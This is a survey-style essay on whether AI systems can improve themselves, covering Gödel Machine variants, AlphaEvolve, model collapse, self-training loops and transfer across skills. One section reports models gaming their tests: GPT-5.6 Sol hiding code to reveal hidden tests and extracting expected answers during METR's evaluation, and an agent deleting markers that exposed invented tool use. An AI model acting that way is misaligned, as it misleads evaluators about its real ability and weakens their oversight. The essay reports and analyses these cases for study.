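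This is probably the clearest evidence so far that a program can get better at improving programs in general. But the first grading agent scored zero because it did not give its answers in the required format, so some of the transferred ability may be skill at fixing such basic faults. The researchers say their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement.

Other successors focus on choosing which agent to modify next. An agent's own score is a poor guide to how well its descendants will perform. According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine therefore rates an agent by the performance of its whole line of descent. If one agent solves 40% of its tasks but its descendants average 30%, and another solves 35% but its descendants average 45%, this method would generally favour the second.

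*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) also allows the judges to change. The system develops both coding agents and programs that review code, and the reviews help decide which agents to keep. Each reviewer stays fixed for a period of the search. A challenger then replaces it only if it does better on a separate set of examples with known answers. After a replacement, the system deletes the scores that depended on the old reviewer, because scores from different reviewers aren't comparable.

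The researchers tested this on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software engineering tasks, using GPT-6 Astra as the language model. In both searches, the coding agents ran on low reasoning effort, a setting that makes the model do less work before it answers.

| Reasoning effort | GPT-6 Astra with a simple coding program | Best agent, fixed judge | Best agent, changing judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 68.8% | 75.0% | 82.1% |
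| Medium | 76.8% | 78.6% | 85.7% |
| High | 83.0% | 82.1% | 85.7% |

The search with a fixed judge levelled off, while the one with a changing judge kept improving for longer. But the advantage over the simple program fell from 13.3 points at low effort to 2.7 at high effort. Much of what the system discovered seems to substitute for longer reasoning by the model. The gap at high effort may be narrow partly because the search never used that setting, but it still suggests that rewriting the code around a model helps less as the model does more of the work itself.

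The evidence is weaker for tasks with no direct test. In proof writing, the system's best prover averaged 4.33 out of 7 and a human-designed prover averaged 4.07, each with a standard error of about 0.4. When Iacob and colleagues left their own grader out of the judging panel, the system's prover scored 4.03 and the human-designed one scored 4.08.

In all these systems the language model's parameters stay fixed. Sakana AI's *Recursive Self-Improvement through Collective Intelligence* (2026) reports an experiment that changed them. Copies of a 27-billion-parameter model worked on research tasks as a team, searched for better ways to organise the team, and judged their own results. The researchers then trained the model on the best team's work. After two cycles, its score per unit of text produced was 1.2 to 1.6 times the original level on four research benchmarks. That measure can rise because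 the answers get better or because they get shorter, and two cycles are too few to establish a trend. Sakana AI also warns that a model judging its own work may mistake its errors for progress.

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang review work on language models that improve themselves and find that in most cases the gains level off quickly. They conclude that no deployed system has convincingly shown that it can keep increasing its own capacity to improve.

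### How AlphaEvolve works

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, rewrites algorithms rather than its own code. It belongs here because some of those algorithms help to train the language models that AlphaEvolve runs on. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) sets out the cycle:

1. A person describes the problem and supplies a starting program and an evaluator, which is code that scores any proposed solution.
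2. AlphaEvolve takes earlier programs from its database and combines them with instructions to make a prompt.
3. Language models propose changes to the code. In the original version, a fast Gemini model supplied a wide range of ideas, and a more powerful one supplied fewer but better suggestions.
4. The evaluator runs and scores each new program.
5. Correct programs with high scores go into the database, and the cycle returns to the second step. To avoid filling the database with near-copies, AlphaEvolve can develop several separate populations or keep the best program of each type, such as the best short one and the best long one.

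One of AlphaEvolve's results concerns multiplying two four-by-four grids of numbers, or matrices. The obvious method takes 64 multiplications of individual numbers. Volker Strassen's method of 1969 takes 49, and AlphaEvolve led to one that takes 48 and also works for complex numbers. AlphaEvolve started with a simple optimisation program that searches for such methods and made 15 successive changes to it, including changes to how the program starts and measures error. The improved program then found the new method.

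Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports results on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. The system matched the best known solution in roughly 75% of cases and improved on it in 20%. A scheduling rule it found for Google's data centres recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources.

The evaluator makes this possible, and writing a good one can be the hardest part. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve for mathematics, found that experts worked hard for many months to find constraints and scoring rules that led to valid solutions. They often discovered what they had left out only after seeing the first results.

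### A faster kernel and Amdahl's law

AlphaEvolve contributed most directly to its own improvement by speeding up a kernel, a small program that performs one basic operation many times. This kernel multiplies large matrices during Gemini's training. According to Google DeepMind, AlphaEvolve made it 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, explains why the second figure is so much smaller than the first. Suppose a part of a job takes a fraction p of the total time, and someone makes that part s times as fast. If the old time was 1, the new time is

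(1 − p) + p/s

and the saving is p(1 − 1/s). If "23% faster" means 1.23 times as fast, then 1 − 1/s is about 0.187. For the saving to be 1%, p must be 0.01 ÷ 0.187, or about 5.3%. The kernel therefore took about 5% of the training time. If AlphaEvolve had found a kernel that took no time at all, training would still have taken almost 95% as long as before.

These figures are approximate. In VentureBeat's *Meet AlphaEvolve, the Google AI that writes its own code*, the DeepMind researcher Alexander Novikov describes the 23% as an improvement in the kernel's running time. If he means that it fell by 23%, the kernel's share was about 4.3%. The 1% is also rounded, and a true saving between 0.5% and 1.5% would put the share between about 3% and 8%. The conclusion would be much the same across that range.

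Each repeat of this speed-up would save less training time. A second speed-up of the same kernel by a factor of 1.23 would save 0.81% of the original training time, and a third would save 0.66%. An endless series would save no more than the 5% of training time that the kernel originally took.

The law limits the gain from speeding up any one part, so AlphaEvolve could achieve more by working on many parts. If it made every part of training 1.23 times as fast, training as a whole would be 1.23 times as fast. AlphaEvolve has already sped up another important kernel by as much as 32.5%. Each part can still be sped up only so far, and parts that engineers have already optimised heavily probably have less room for improvement.

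The feedback to AlphaEvolve itself is also weak. A 1% saving shortens a 90-day training run by less than a day. It doesn't make the resulting model better at writing algorithms unless Google uses the saved computing time for more training or experiments. People also decide which problems AlphaEvolve works on next. However, the 1% doesn't include the time saved for researchers. Google DeepMind says that optimising a kernel used to take experts weeks and now takes days of automated experiments. If the same holds for other bottlenecks in AI research, the saving in researchers' time could matter more than the faster kernel.

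### Later uses of AlphaEvolve

Researchers have since applied AlphaEvolve to a wider range of problems. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) cites a result on the travelling salesman problem, the problem of finding the shortest route through a set of cities. AlphaEvolve helped establish new limits on how closely any fast algorithm can approximate the best route. In 2026, researchers used AlphaEvolve to adapt a method of computing on encrypted data to Google's AI chips. Other groups have built open-source systems on the same principle, such as OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve.

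Google Cloud, which sells access to the system, says that the payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of its models. That speedup would be far bigger than the one for Gemini. By Amdahl's law, the parts that changed must have taken at least half of Klarna's original training time. Large gains of this kind are easiest to find the first time anyone looks for them, so if the figure is right, the most likely explanation is that Klarna's training process had much more room for improvement than Google's.

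These results show that the method works on many problems, but they don't show that gains have grown over successive rounds of AlphaEvolve and Gemini improving each other. Showing this would require figures for several rounds of the same loop.

### A learning rule found by machine

The systems discussed so far mostly change the code around a fixed language model, or code that makes training cheaper. Learning rules are more central to the question because they determine how experience changes a system's parameters. Walsh objected that human researchers, not the systems themselves, had made the advances in learning algorithms. There is now good evidence against a stronger claim, that machines cannot learn such rules at all.

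In *Discovering State-of-the-Art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, published in *Nature* in 2025, Oh, Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind used a machine to find a rule for reinforcement learning. AlphaGo Zero learned by a fixed formula that moved its predictions towards the result of the game and the output of its search. In the new system, a second neural network, called the meta-network, takes in a record of an agent's actions, its predictions and the rewards that followed, and outputs the targets that the agent's predictions and choices should move towards.

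Training has two loops. In the inner loop, a population of agents plays games and learns from targets the meta-network produces. In the outer loop, the training procedure adjusts the meta-network so that agents that learn from it earn more reward. Suppose one small change to the meta-network leaves agents averaging 110 points after a period of learning, and another leaves them averaging 95. The outer loop moves the meta-network towards the first, though it finds the direction by calculus rather than by trying every option.

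The researchers tuned the rule on 57 Atari video games, where it outperformed the best human-designed rules. They then froze it and used it to train new agents in environments it had not been tuned on. On ProcGen, a set of games whose levels change each time, it outperformed established methods, including MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero. It also did well in NetHack, a complicated dungeon game. Rules tuned on a larger and more varied set of environments performed even better.

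The rule succeeded on new games, where it should have failed if it had learned only the peculiarities of Atari. But all the tests were computer games with a clear score, so they don't show that the rule would help with tasks where success is hard to measure.

The discovery process was fixed. People designed the meta-network, chose the games and wrote the outer loop, which used a conventional learning method to adjust the meta-network. The new rule trains better game-playing agents, but those agents can't design a better meta-network. For the process to become recursive, the researchers would have to use the discovered rule in the outer loop, check that it found a better rule, and repeat this several times.

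## Why a self-training loop needs a test outside itself

AlphaZero, AlphaProof and AlphaEvolve produce most of the games, proofs and programs that they learn from or build on, but the rules of Go, the Lean proof checker and the evaluator code determine which ones succeed. Each of these is an outside test, a check whose result doesn't come from the system being improved. In a closed loop, the data, targets and judgements all come from the system itself.

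The difference matters because language models can generate almost unlimited training text. If a model could improve by training only on its own text, runaway growth would need little more than computing power. In *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) use a short calculation to show why a model can't improve this way.

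### Training a model to copy itself

Suppose a language model produces outputs with probabilities Q, and a successor with probabilities R trains on those outputs. Standard training gives the successor a loss of −log R(x) for each output x, so the loss is high when the successor gave that output a low probability. Averaged over unlimited text from the old model, the loss is

H(Q) + KL(Q‖R)

H(Q) is the entropy of the old model's output, the same measure of unpredictability that limits the self-improving sorter. The successor can't change H(Q). KL(Q‖R), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(Q(x)/R(x)) over the old model's outputs. It is zero when R = Q and positive otherwise, so the best possible successor is an exact copy of the old model.

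For example, suppose the old model answers a question wrongly 80% of the time and correctly 20%. A successor that answers in the same proportions has an average loss of 0.72 bits on the old model's answers. A successor that answers correctly 80% of the time has a loss of 1.92 bits, so training would push it back towards the wrong answer.

In practice the sample is finite, which makes things worse. Zenil and colleagues measure diversity by V = 1 − Σq², where q is the probability of each possible output. V is the chance that two outputs picked at random will differ. Suppose each generation takes N samples from the last and copies their frequencies exactly. The share of an output with probability q then has an average of q and a variance of q(1 − q)/N, so its squared share averages q² + q(1 − q)/N. Adding this up over all outputs gives

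expected new V = (1 − 1/N) × old V

With 1,000 samples per generation, about 37% of the diversity is left after 1,000 generations. Eventually only one output remains, determined by chance. In the example above, it would be the wrong answer 80% of the time.

This result doesn't predict how fast real networks will degrade, because they don't copy frequencies exactly. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) treats the drift of a model's parameters as a random walk and finds that biased estimates speed up the drift.

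Outside data can stop the drift. Let P be an outside source, such as human writing, and let each generation mix in a share α of it:

new Q = αP + (1 − α) × old Q

Each update multiplies the gap between the model and P by 1 − α, where α is the share of outside data in the mix. Zenil and colleagues show that the gap can still close if α shrinks toward zero, as long as it shrinks slowly enough. For example, if the updates are numbered from t = 0 and α = 1/(t + 2), the gap shrinks by factors of 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, which multiply to 1/(t + 1) after t updates. After 999 updates, a thousandth of the original gap is left, and outside data makes up only about a thousandth of each mix.

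If α = 1/(t + 2)² instead, the factors are 3/4, 8/9, 15/16 and so on. Their product never falls below 1/2, so at least half of the initial error always remains. The two cases differ in the total amount of correction. The sum 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … grows without limit, while 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … stays below 0.65. With finite samples, N must also grow fast enough to keep random noise small compared with the correction.

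Even the successful schedule only brings the model to P. If P is human writing, the model ends up matching human writing. To go beyond P, the loop needs a way to select better outputs over typical ones, and these formulas don't include one.

The calculation rules out less than the paper's subtitle, which claims that self-improvement and the singularity "Are Not Near Without Symbolic Model Synthesis". Zenil and colleagues define symbolic model synthesis as building and testing explicit structures such as programs or equations, and they accept that a neural network could do it. Their argument therefore counts against closed loops, not against language models in general. If developers filter a model's output before training a successor on it, the successor has a new target, and any improvement comes from the filter.

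### What the data-processing inequality forbids

A more general result in information theory seems to rule out self-training altogether. Let M be an unknown fact about the world, D everything a system has to go on, and Y whatever the system works out from D. The mutual information I(M; Y) is the number of bits that Y reveals about M. The data-processing inequality says that

I(M; Y) ≤ I(M; D)

Processing evidence can't add information about the world that the evidence didn't contain. A model with no evidence about a coin toss can write a million pages about it and still have only an even chance of guessing the result.

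However, the inequality doesn't measure how much of the available information a system has already found. Zenil and colleagues give the example of a list of zeros with a single 1 in it. The full list determines the position of the 1, but a program still has to search for it. If the list has 1,024 entries, identifying the position takes 10 bits. A program that has checked half of the entries has gained 5.5 bits on average, and one that has checked them all has gained 10. The program gains this information through computation alone, since the list doesn't change.

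Self-play works the same way. The rules of Go already determine perfect play, so AlphaZero adds no information about Go. It uses computation to turn some of the information in the rules into skill. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) makes a similar point about synthetic data, which the inequality appears to make worthless. The paper defines a measure of how much structure a learner with limited computing power can extract from data, and finds that computation can increase that amount.

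The inequality can't settle whether an intelligence explosion is possible. In mathematics, where the axioms already imply every provable theorem, it leaves a lot of room for improvement. But to learn facts that the existing evidence doesn't determine, a system has to make new observations, however clever it is.

### Model collapse

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, tested what happens when language models learn from each other's output. In the process they call "model collapse", models first lose rare cases and later produce output that has little in common with the original data.

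The researchers trained OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia text. They then trained each new generation on an artificial data set of the same size, generated by the previous one. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options the model chooses between at each step, so lower is better. When they kept none of the original text, perplexity on real Wikipedia text rose from 20 to 28. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth generation produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original text in each round, performance fell only slightly.

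Finite samples are one cause. A phrase with a one-in-a-thousand probability has about a 37% chance of not appearing in a sample of a thousand, and once it is gone, later generations can't learn it. Two other causes, according to Shumailov and colleagues, are networks that can't represent the data exactly and training procedures that don't find the best fit. These errors add up over the generations.

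Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that such experiments replace the old data in every round, whereas data on the internet accumulates. They trained series of small language models, of 9 million to 125 million parameters, on simple children's stories. When the stories written by each generation of models replaced the previous ones, the error rose with every round. The error stayed level or fell when they added the new stories to the old ones instead. They also tried replacing the old stories with a set of model-written stories as large as the combined set. The models still got worse, though more slowly, so more data alone didn't explain the benefit of keeping the old stories.

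A version of the result has also been proved for linear models. When new data replaces the old, every generation adds the same amount of error, so the hundredth has 100 times as much as the first. When the data accumulates, the i-th generation adds only about 1/i² as much as the first, and the total never exceeds about 1.64 times the first generation's error.

Accumulation worked less well for images of faces. The error still rose slowly, and details such as glasses disappeared.

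Some of the later disagreement is over what counts as model collapse. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions in 28 papers. In one experiment, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse because the error had risen, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues disagreed because it had stopped rising. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the worst predictions depend on deleting all the old data, which developers have no reason to do, but that the loss of rare cases is a real threat. Schaeffer also helped lead the accumulation study, so their verdict on it isn't fully independent.

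Researchers also disagree about substance. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, accumulation can prevent collapse even as the share of real data shrinks towards zero. It also constructs artificial cases where those assumptions don't hold and collapse happens arbitrarily fast. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites work arguing that accumulation only delays collapse and that each round may need fresh real data. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) says collapse is inevitable when models train only on synthetic data. But *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026), which studies networks of models that learn from each other, describes a model that trains only on synthetic data and doesn't collapse, because its source is stable.

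The evidence for keeping old data is good, but in these studies accumulating data only keeps the error stable enough that models don't get much worse, which is still far from making them improve.

### Absolute Zero

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, gave a language model an outside test but no outside problems to practise on. The model sets itself coding problems and solves them, and the programming language Python determines the right answers. Each problem involves a program, an input and an output, with one of the three missing. The model may have to predict what a program will output, find an input that leads to a given output, or write a program that fits a set of examples. One cycle goes roughly as follows:

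1. The model looks at a few earlier problems and proposes a different one, usually a program and an input.
2. Python runs the program. If it crashes, uses forbidden software packages or gives different results on two runs, the system discards it. Otherwise Python's output completes the problem.
3. The model tries to solve the problem, and Python checks its answer.
4. Training rewards the model for correct answers and for proposing useful problems.

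A problem is useful if it is hard but not impossible. The system estimates the model's success rate, r, from several attempts. The reward for proposing the problem is 1 − r, or zero if every attempt fails. For example, the reward is 0.75 if the model succeeds in two of eight attempts and 0.25 if it succeeds in six.

The second step keeps the loop from being closed. The model may be wrong about what its own program does, but Python will still produce the correct output. Training can therefore move the model away from its most common answer, which it could never do if the model only copied its own text.

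Zhao and colleagues started from the Qwen2.5-Coder models and gave the system one example problem, a program that returns its input unchanged. They tested the resulting models on standard benchmarks written by people.

| Starting model | Average code score, before and after | Average maths score, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 51.2 → 54.9 | 18.8 → 26.5 |
| 7 billion parameters | 56.6 → 61.6 | 23.9 → 39.1 |
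| 14 billion parameters | 60.0 → 63.6 | 20.2 → 43.0 |

The model's larger gains were in mathematics, which it hadn't practised. Other models trained on coding problems written by people gained an average of only 0.65 points in mathematics. The first model's gains show transfer from one task to another, which is one of the conditions for runaway growth from a single task.

But it isn't clear how much of the mathematical skill was new. The "zero" refers only to this stage of training, since the Qwen models had already learned from a huge amount of text. A version of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that its developers had trained to follow instructions scored 37.0 in mathematics, close to the 39.1 that Absolute Zero reached from the coding version. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a theory that could explain this, in which self-training mostly "sharpens" a model,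 making it more likely to give good answers that it could already produce.

The smallest model also seemed to level off on the kinds of problem it practised, while the larger ones were still improving after 200 training steps. Progress might still slow in a longer run because, according to *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), models that set their own problems tend to settle on a narrow range that earns the reward, which leaves them with less to learn from. Absolute Zero also never changes its training algorithm or reward formula, so it is self-improvement but not recursive self-improvement.

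### Agreement as a substitute for a test

For many problems, no program can check the answer. One alternative is to ask the model the same question many times and treat its most common answer as correct. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) tried this on mathematics problems. The model produced 32 solutions to each problem, and training rewarded those that reached the most common answer.

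Training a model on its own most common answers can work for a while, because correct answers tend to agree and wrong answers often differ from each other. If a model gets a problem right 40% of the time and its wrong answers are all different, the most common answer will nearly always be right, and training will push the 40% towards 100%. But if it gives one particular wrong answer 50% of the time, training will make that mistake more common.

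Shafayat and colleagues found that self-training worked about as well as training on the true answers for two of their three problem sets. On the third, a set of 17,398 competition problems, accuracy on new problems peaked after about 400 to 600 training steps and then fell sharply, while the reward the model gave itself shot up. That reward depended on the model's answers agreeing with one another, and the surest way to get agreement is to give the same answer to every question. The model more or less learned to do this, and its responses became nearly random text followed by the same final answer.

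In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), a model trained by majority vote on science questions answered 0 every time, even when its reasoning contained the right answer. When asked how much sucrose a solution needed, it worked out 68.4 grams, answered 0 and received the full reward.

Some versions of self-training last longer. The method in *Co-rewarding* (2025), which also uses rephrased versions of each question, remained stable on three models for which simple majority voting collapsed. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) investigates when a majority vote can replace real checking, and says researchers still haven't settled when training without known answers works. Shafayat and colleagues suggest using a small set of problems with known answers to decide when to stop training, before the collapse. That would solve the practical problem, but it brings back an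 outside test.

### When the model games the test

An outside test isn't useful if a model can get a high score without doing the task. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, ran into this problem when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half of the time. Most of the tasks are in software, and the results are scored automatically.

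GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same set-up. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

The estimate of the time horizon depended almost entirely on what METR did with these attempts.

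| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that 11.3 hours is about the same as Claude Opus 4.6's figure, while 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks. METR didn't consider any of the three figures robust. It judged that the model wasn't far ahead of its rivals, but based this on scores OpenAI supplied from other benchmarks and on the general trend in AI progress. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

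All of METR's figures come from the same finished model, so the scoring rule affected only the estimate. In a training loop, it would also affect the model. If the loop counted undetected cheating as success, it would reward cheating along with real skill, and might reward cheating more than skill if cheating were easier. A rising score would then be weak evidence that the system was getting better at the task. The Darwin Gödel Machine reports a small-scale example in which an agent earned a perfect score by deleting the markers that exposed invented tool use.

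Developers can fix each loophole they find, but a more capable model may find others. METR has a related worry about its own work. It is reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol's bad behaviour was easy to see, but says that if a future model visibly misbehaves much less, it might have learned to avoid detection. A fall in detected cheating could mean that the model is more honest or that the test no longer catches its cheating.

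### When the test itself has to improve

In Go and formal mathematics, the test can stay the same while the player or prover gets better. Zenil and colleagues argue that broad self-improvement is harder because the evaluator may have to improve too. An intelligence explosion would involve new fields, new goals and changes to the evaluator itself. As the system controls more of these, fewer outside checks remain to distinguish progress from agreement with its own judgments.

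*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) models a self-training loop whose test is fixed but imperfect. A learner estimates some unknown quantities, generates data from its estimates, and retrains on the data that a verifier accepts. The verifier has its own estimates of these quantities. At first, filtering removes noise and the learner improves. If the amount of accepted data keeps growing, the learner's estimates converge on the verifier's, whether or not those are correct.

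Suppose the verifier's estimate is 1 unit away from the truth. A learner that starts 3 units away will improve until it is 1 unit away and then stop. A learner that starts half a unit away will end up worse than it began. A stricter verifier gets the learner to the same place faster.

Yi and colleagues saw a similar pattern with a program that generates images of handwritten digits. It started with 500 real images and, in each round, retrained on the best 10% of its own output, as judged by a verifier trained on 60,000 real images. After 40 rounds, it scored 21.17 on a standard measure of image quality where lower is better, compared with 17.56 for a generator trained directly on the 60,000 images. The loop had passed on much of what the verifier had learned but hadn't gone beyond it. With weaker verifiers, the gains stopped early or reversed. The mathematical proof covers only linear models,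 and Yi and colleagues point out that for language there may be no single "true" model to converge on.

Despite this result, letting the verifier learn from the system it judges is risky because their errors can reinforce each other. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* calls this a self-confirming loop. When the reward depends on the model's confidence, training is most likely to strengthen the mistakes that the model is most sure about. The survey adds that such failures leave signs the loop could monitor, such as a narrowing range of outputs. A system could use those signs to decide when to stop, but not to identify which of its beliefs were wrong.

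Developers of working systems have mostly dealt with this by keeping the judge separate from the model being trained. *CARE* (2026) describes a customer-service model that learns from its own conversations, while a more powerful model from another company identifies and diagnoses its failures. The developers chose this arrangement because they expected a model that diagnosed itself to reinforce its own errors. The Red Queen Gödel Machine replaces its judges, but a new judge must first do better than the old one on examples with known answers. Both approaches still depend on somebody to improve the more powerful model or supply harder examples.

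A judge doesn't always need to be as capable as the system it judges. Checking a formal proof is much easier than finding one, so a simple proof checker can guide a prover far beyond human ability without any improvement to the checker. Runaway growth is easiest to imagine for such tasks. It is much harder to check whether a research project was worth doing or whether a new theory of physics is true. Zenil and colleagues say that a system working on such questions would have to help design its own tests, including deciding what to measure and which experiments could prove it wrong. Even if it did this without human help, the loop wouldn't be closed as long as the system didn't also decide the results.

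## Language as a single training task that yields many skills

Language models are the best available example of one training task leading to broad ability. In the first stage of training, a language model has a single task, predicting the next piece of text, and a single score. Training on text has produced systems that can translate, write programs, solve mathematics problems and answer questions about physics. AlphaZero's training on Go also used a single score, but it produced a program that can only play Go.

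### How one score rewards many skills

A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The probability of a whole passage is the product of these:

p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Each factor is the probability of a token given all the tokens before it. The training loss is the negative logarithm of this product, which is a sum with one term for each token.

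Consider this short story with three words missing:

"Anna put seven marbles in the blue box and then four more, which made ___. While she was out, Ben moved them all to the red box. He bumped the table, and a cup rolled off the edge and landed on the ___. Anna came back for her marbles and looked first in the ___ box."

The missing words are "eleven", "floor" and "blue". The first depends on arithmetic, and the second on the fact that unsupported objects fall. The third depends on what Anna believes, since she doesn't know the marbles are in the red box. The probabilities below are invented to illustrate how much each skill helps in predicting the missing word.

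| Next word | Probability without the skill | Loss | Probability with the skill | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eleven | 5% (any of 20 numbers) | 4.32 bits | 90% | 0.15 bits |
| floor | 10% (any of 10 surfaces) | 3.32 bits | 90% | 0.15 bits |
| blue | 10% (the model expects "red") | 3.32 bits | 90% | 0.15 bits |

Learning arithmetic, physics or psychology reduces a language model's error in predicting the next word, because people write about all three and the next word often depends on them. Nobody has to design a separate reward for each skill.

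The reward for learning a skill depends on how often the skill matters. If one token in 10,000 depends on addition, learning to add saves about 4.2 bits on that token but only 0.0004 bits per token on average. Grammar affects almost every token, so learning it saves far more on average. This probably helps explain why small models write fluently but calculate badly, and why some skills appear only with more data and larger networks.

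The loss doesn't determine how a model arrives at its probabilities. A model could memorise that seven and four make eleven. Memorising gets harder with larger numbers, since there are 810,000 ordered pairs of three-digit numbers and most of their sums seldom appear in print. A general method of adding would take up less of the network, but a set of partial rules could also achieve a low loss. Zenil and colleagues also distinguish between what the loss requires and what a network may learn to reduce it.

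Predicting a text can also take more skill than writing it. Someone can multiply 89 by 97 and then write, "The prime factors of 8,633 are 89 and 97." A model that reads the sentence from left to right has to factorise 8,633 to predict the ending. The skills that predicting human writing rewards are therefore not simply limited to human level, although training a model only on its own text would not improve its skills further.

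A language model can also output a proof, a program or a new training method, while AlphaZero cannot express ideas about learning algorithms. Walsh objected that skill at a task such as speech recognition doesn't bring skill at improving the learning system itself. Text prediction differs at least in that some of its training data is about how to build learning systems.

### Whether narrow training spreads

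Text covers many subjects, so training on it naturally produces many skills. Less obviously, further training on one subject may improve others, as Absolute Zero's gains in mathematics after practising on code suggest. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, found that whether improvement carries over to other subjects depends heavily on the training method.

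Researchers trained two copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, a 14-billion-parameter language model, on the same mathematics problems. A larger model wrote solutions, the researchers kept those with correct answers, and the first copy learned to reproduce them token by token. The second copy learned by reinforcement learning, writing its own solutions and receiving a reward when the final answer was correct.

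| Test | Original model | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (MATH500) | 60.4 | 85.0 | 87.8 |
| Advanced science questions (GPQA) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| Recognising invented facts (HaluEval) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

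Both methods improved the model's mathematics by a similar amount. But imitation made the model worse at programming and much worse at following instructions, while reinforcement learning improved programming by 11 points and did no harm on any of these tests. Imitating solutions without long reasoning improved mathematics less and caused similar losses in programming and following instructions.

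Huan and colleagues think that imitation disturbs more of what a model already knows than reinforcement learning does. They found that the networks' internal activity on mathematics problems shifted less than half as far after reinforcement learning as after imitation. Reinforcement learning mainly changed the probabilities of words that organise an argument, such as "But" and "So", while imitation changed the probabilities of many words that had little to do with the task. This fits how the two methods work, since imitation pushes every token towards another model's style, whereas reinforcement learning starts from text the model already writes and makes the successful attempts more likely.

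They saw the same pattern in a survey of more than 20 publicly available reasoning models. They scored each model by calculating its average relative gain on other tasks as a percentage of its relative gain in mathematics. A model that improved by 50% in mathematics and by 10% elsewhere would score 20. Models trained by reinforcement learning consistently scored higher, whatever their size or design, while many trained by imitation had negative scores on tasks that need little reasoning.

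The index can exaggerate transfer because it uses relative gains. A rise from 10.7 to 65.4 in planning counts as an improvement of more than 500%. Both training methods produced a jump of that size, which suggests that the original model often failed to give an answer in the expected form. Learning to finish a solution and state the answer would raise scores on many tests without making the model much better at planning. This is less likely to explain the programming result, because imitation also taught the model to finish its answers, yet its programming got worse.

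These results satisfy part of the transfer condition for runaway growth, because training on one subject can improve another. However, the model had already learned some programming from text, and mathematics training may mostly have helped it use what it knew. AlphaZero's chess network had no such skills outside chess. Huan and colleagues also tested only one round of training, so it is unknown whether a second round would improve as wide a range of skills as the first.

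### General models against purpose-built systems

If general training transfers well enough, a broad model should eventually beat systems built for a single task. Some of the clearest recent evidence comes from software engineering. In the 2026 experiments with the Red Queen Gödel Machine, the best specially developed coding agent led a simple coding program by only 2.7 percentage points when both used high reasoning effort.

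Both systems ran on GPT-6 Astra, so the comparison is between a general model's own ability and the benefit of purpose-built code around it, not between a general model and a specialised one. In mathematics, general and specialised systems have also become harder to separate. AlphaProof was specialised, but a general language model translated its training problems into Lean.

Components other than next-word prediction may account for some of what general models achieve. Zenil and colleagues point out that recent systems such as Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Astra also construct and test explicit programs, and argue that these systems are no longer purely statistical language models. Running its own code before answering gives a model an external check that next-word prediction doesn't provide.

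General models can still perform worse than very simple specialized methods on unfamiliar data. Zenil and colleagues tested 26 language models, with 0.8 billion to 35 billion parameters, on streams of symbols generated by programs. They compared the models with a rule that predicts each symbol from how often it has appeared so far.

A sensible general predictor never has to fall far behind such a rule. If it gives the counting rule a weight of 0.10 among its hypotheses, the probability it assigns to any stream is at least a tenth of the rule's. Its total loss therefore can't exceed the rule's by more than log₂(1/0.10), or 3.32 bits, however long the stream is. All 26 models exceeded this limit. After 24 symbols, the best was 4.5 bits behind the rule and the median was 36.5 bits behind.

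Over 256 symbols, the three models closest to the limit levelled off 7 to 13 bits behind it, as if they gave the counting rule a weight between 1/128 and 1/8,192. Others kept falling further behind. These were fairly small models, and a larger one might do better or write a program to analyse the stream. But learning to predict text evidently didn't make them all-purpose predictors. They learned the skills that matter for text, and streams like these are rare in ordinary writing.

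### The objection that text has no meaning of its own

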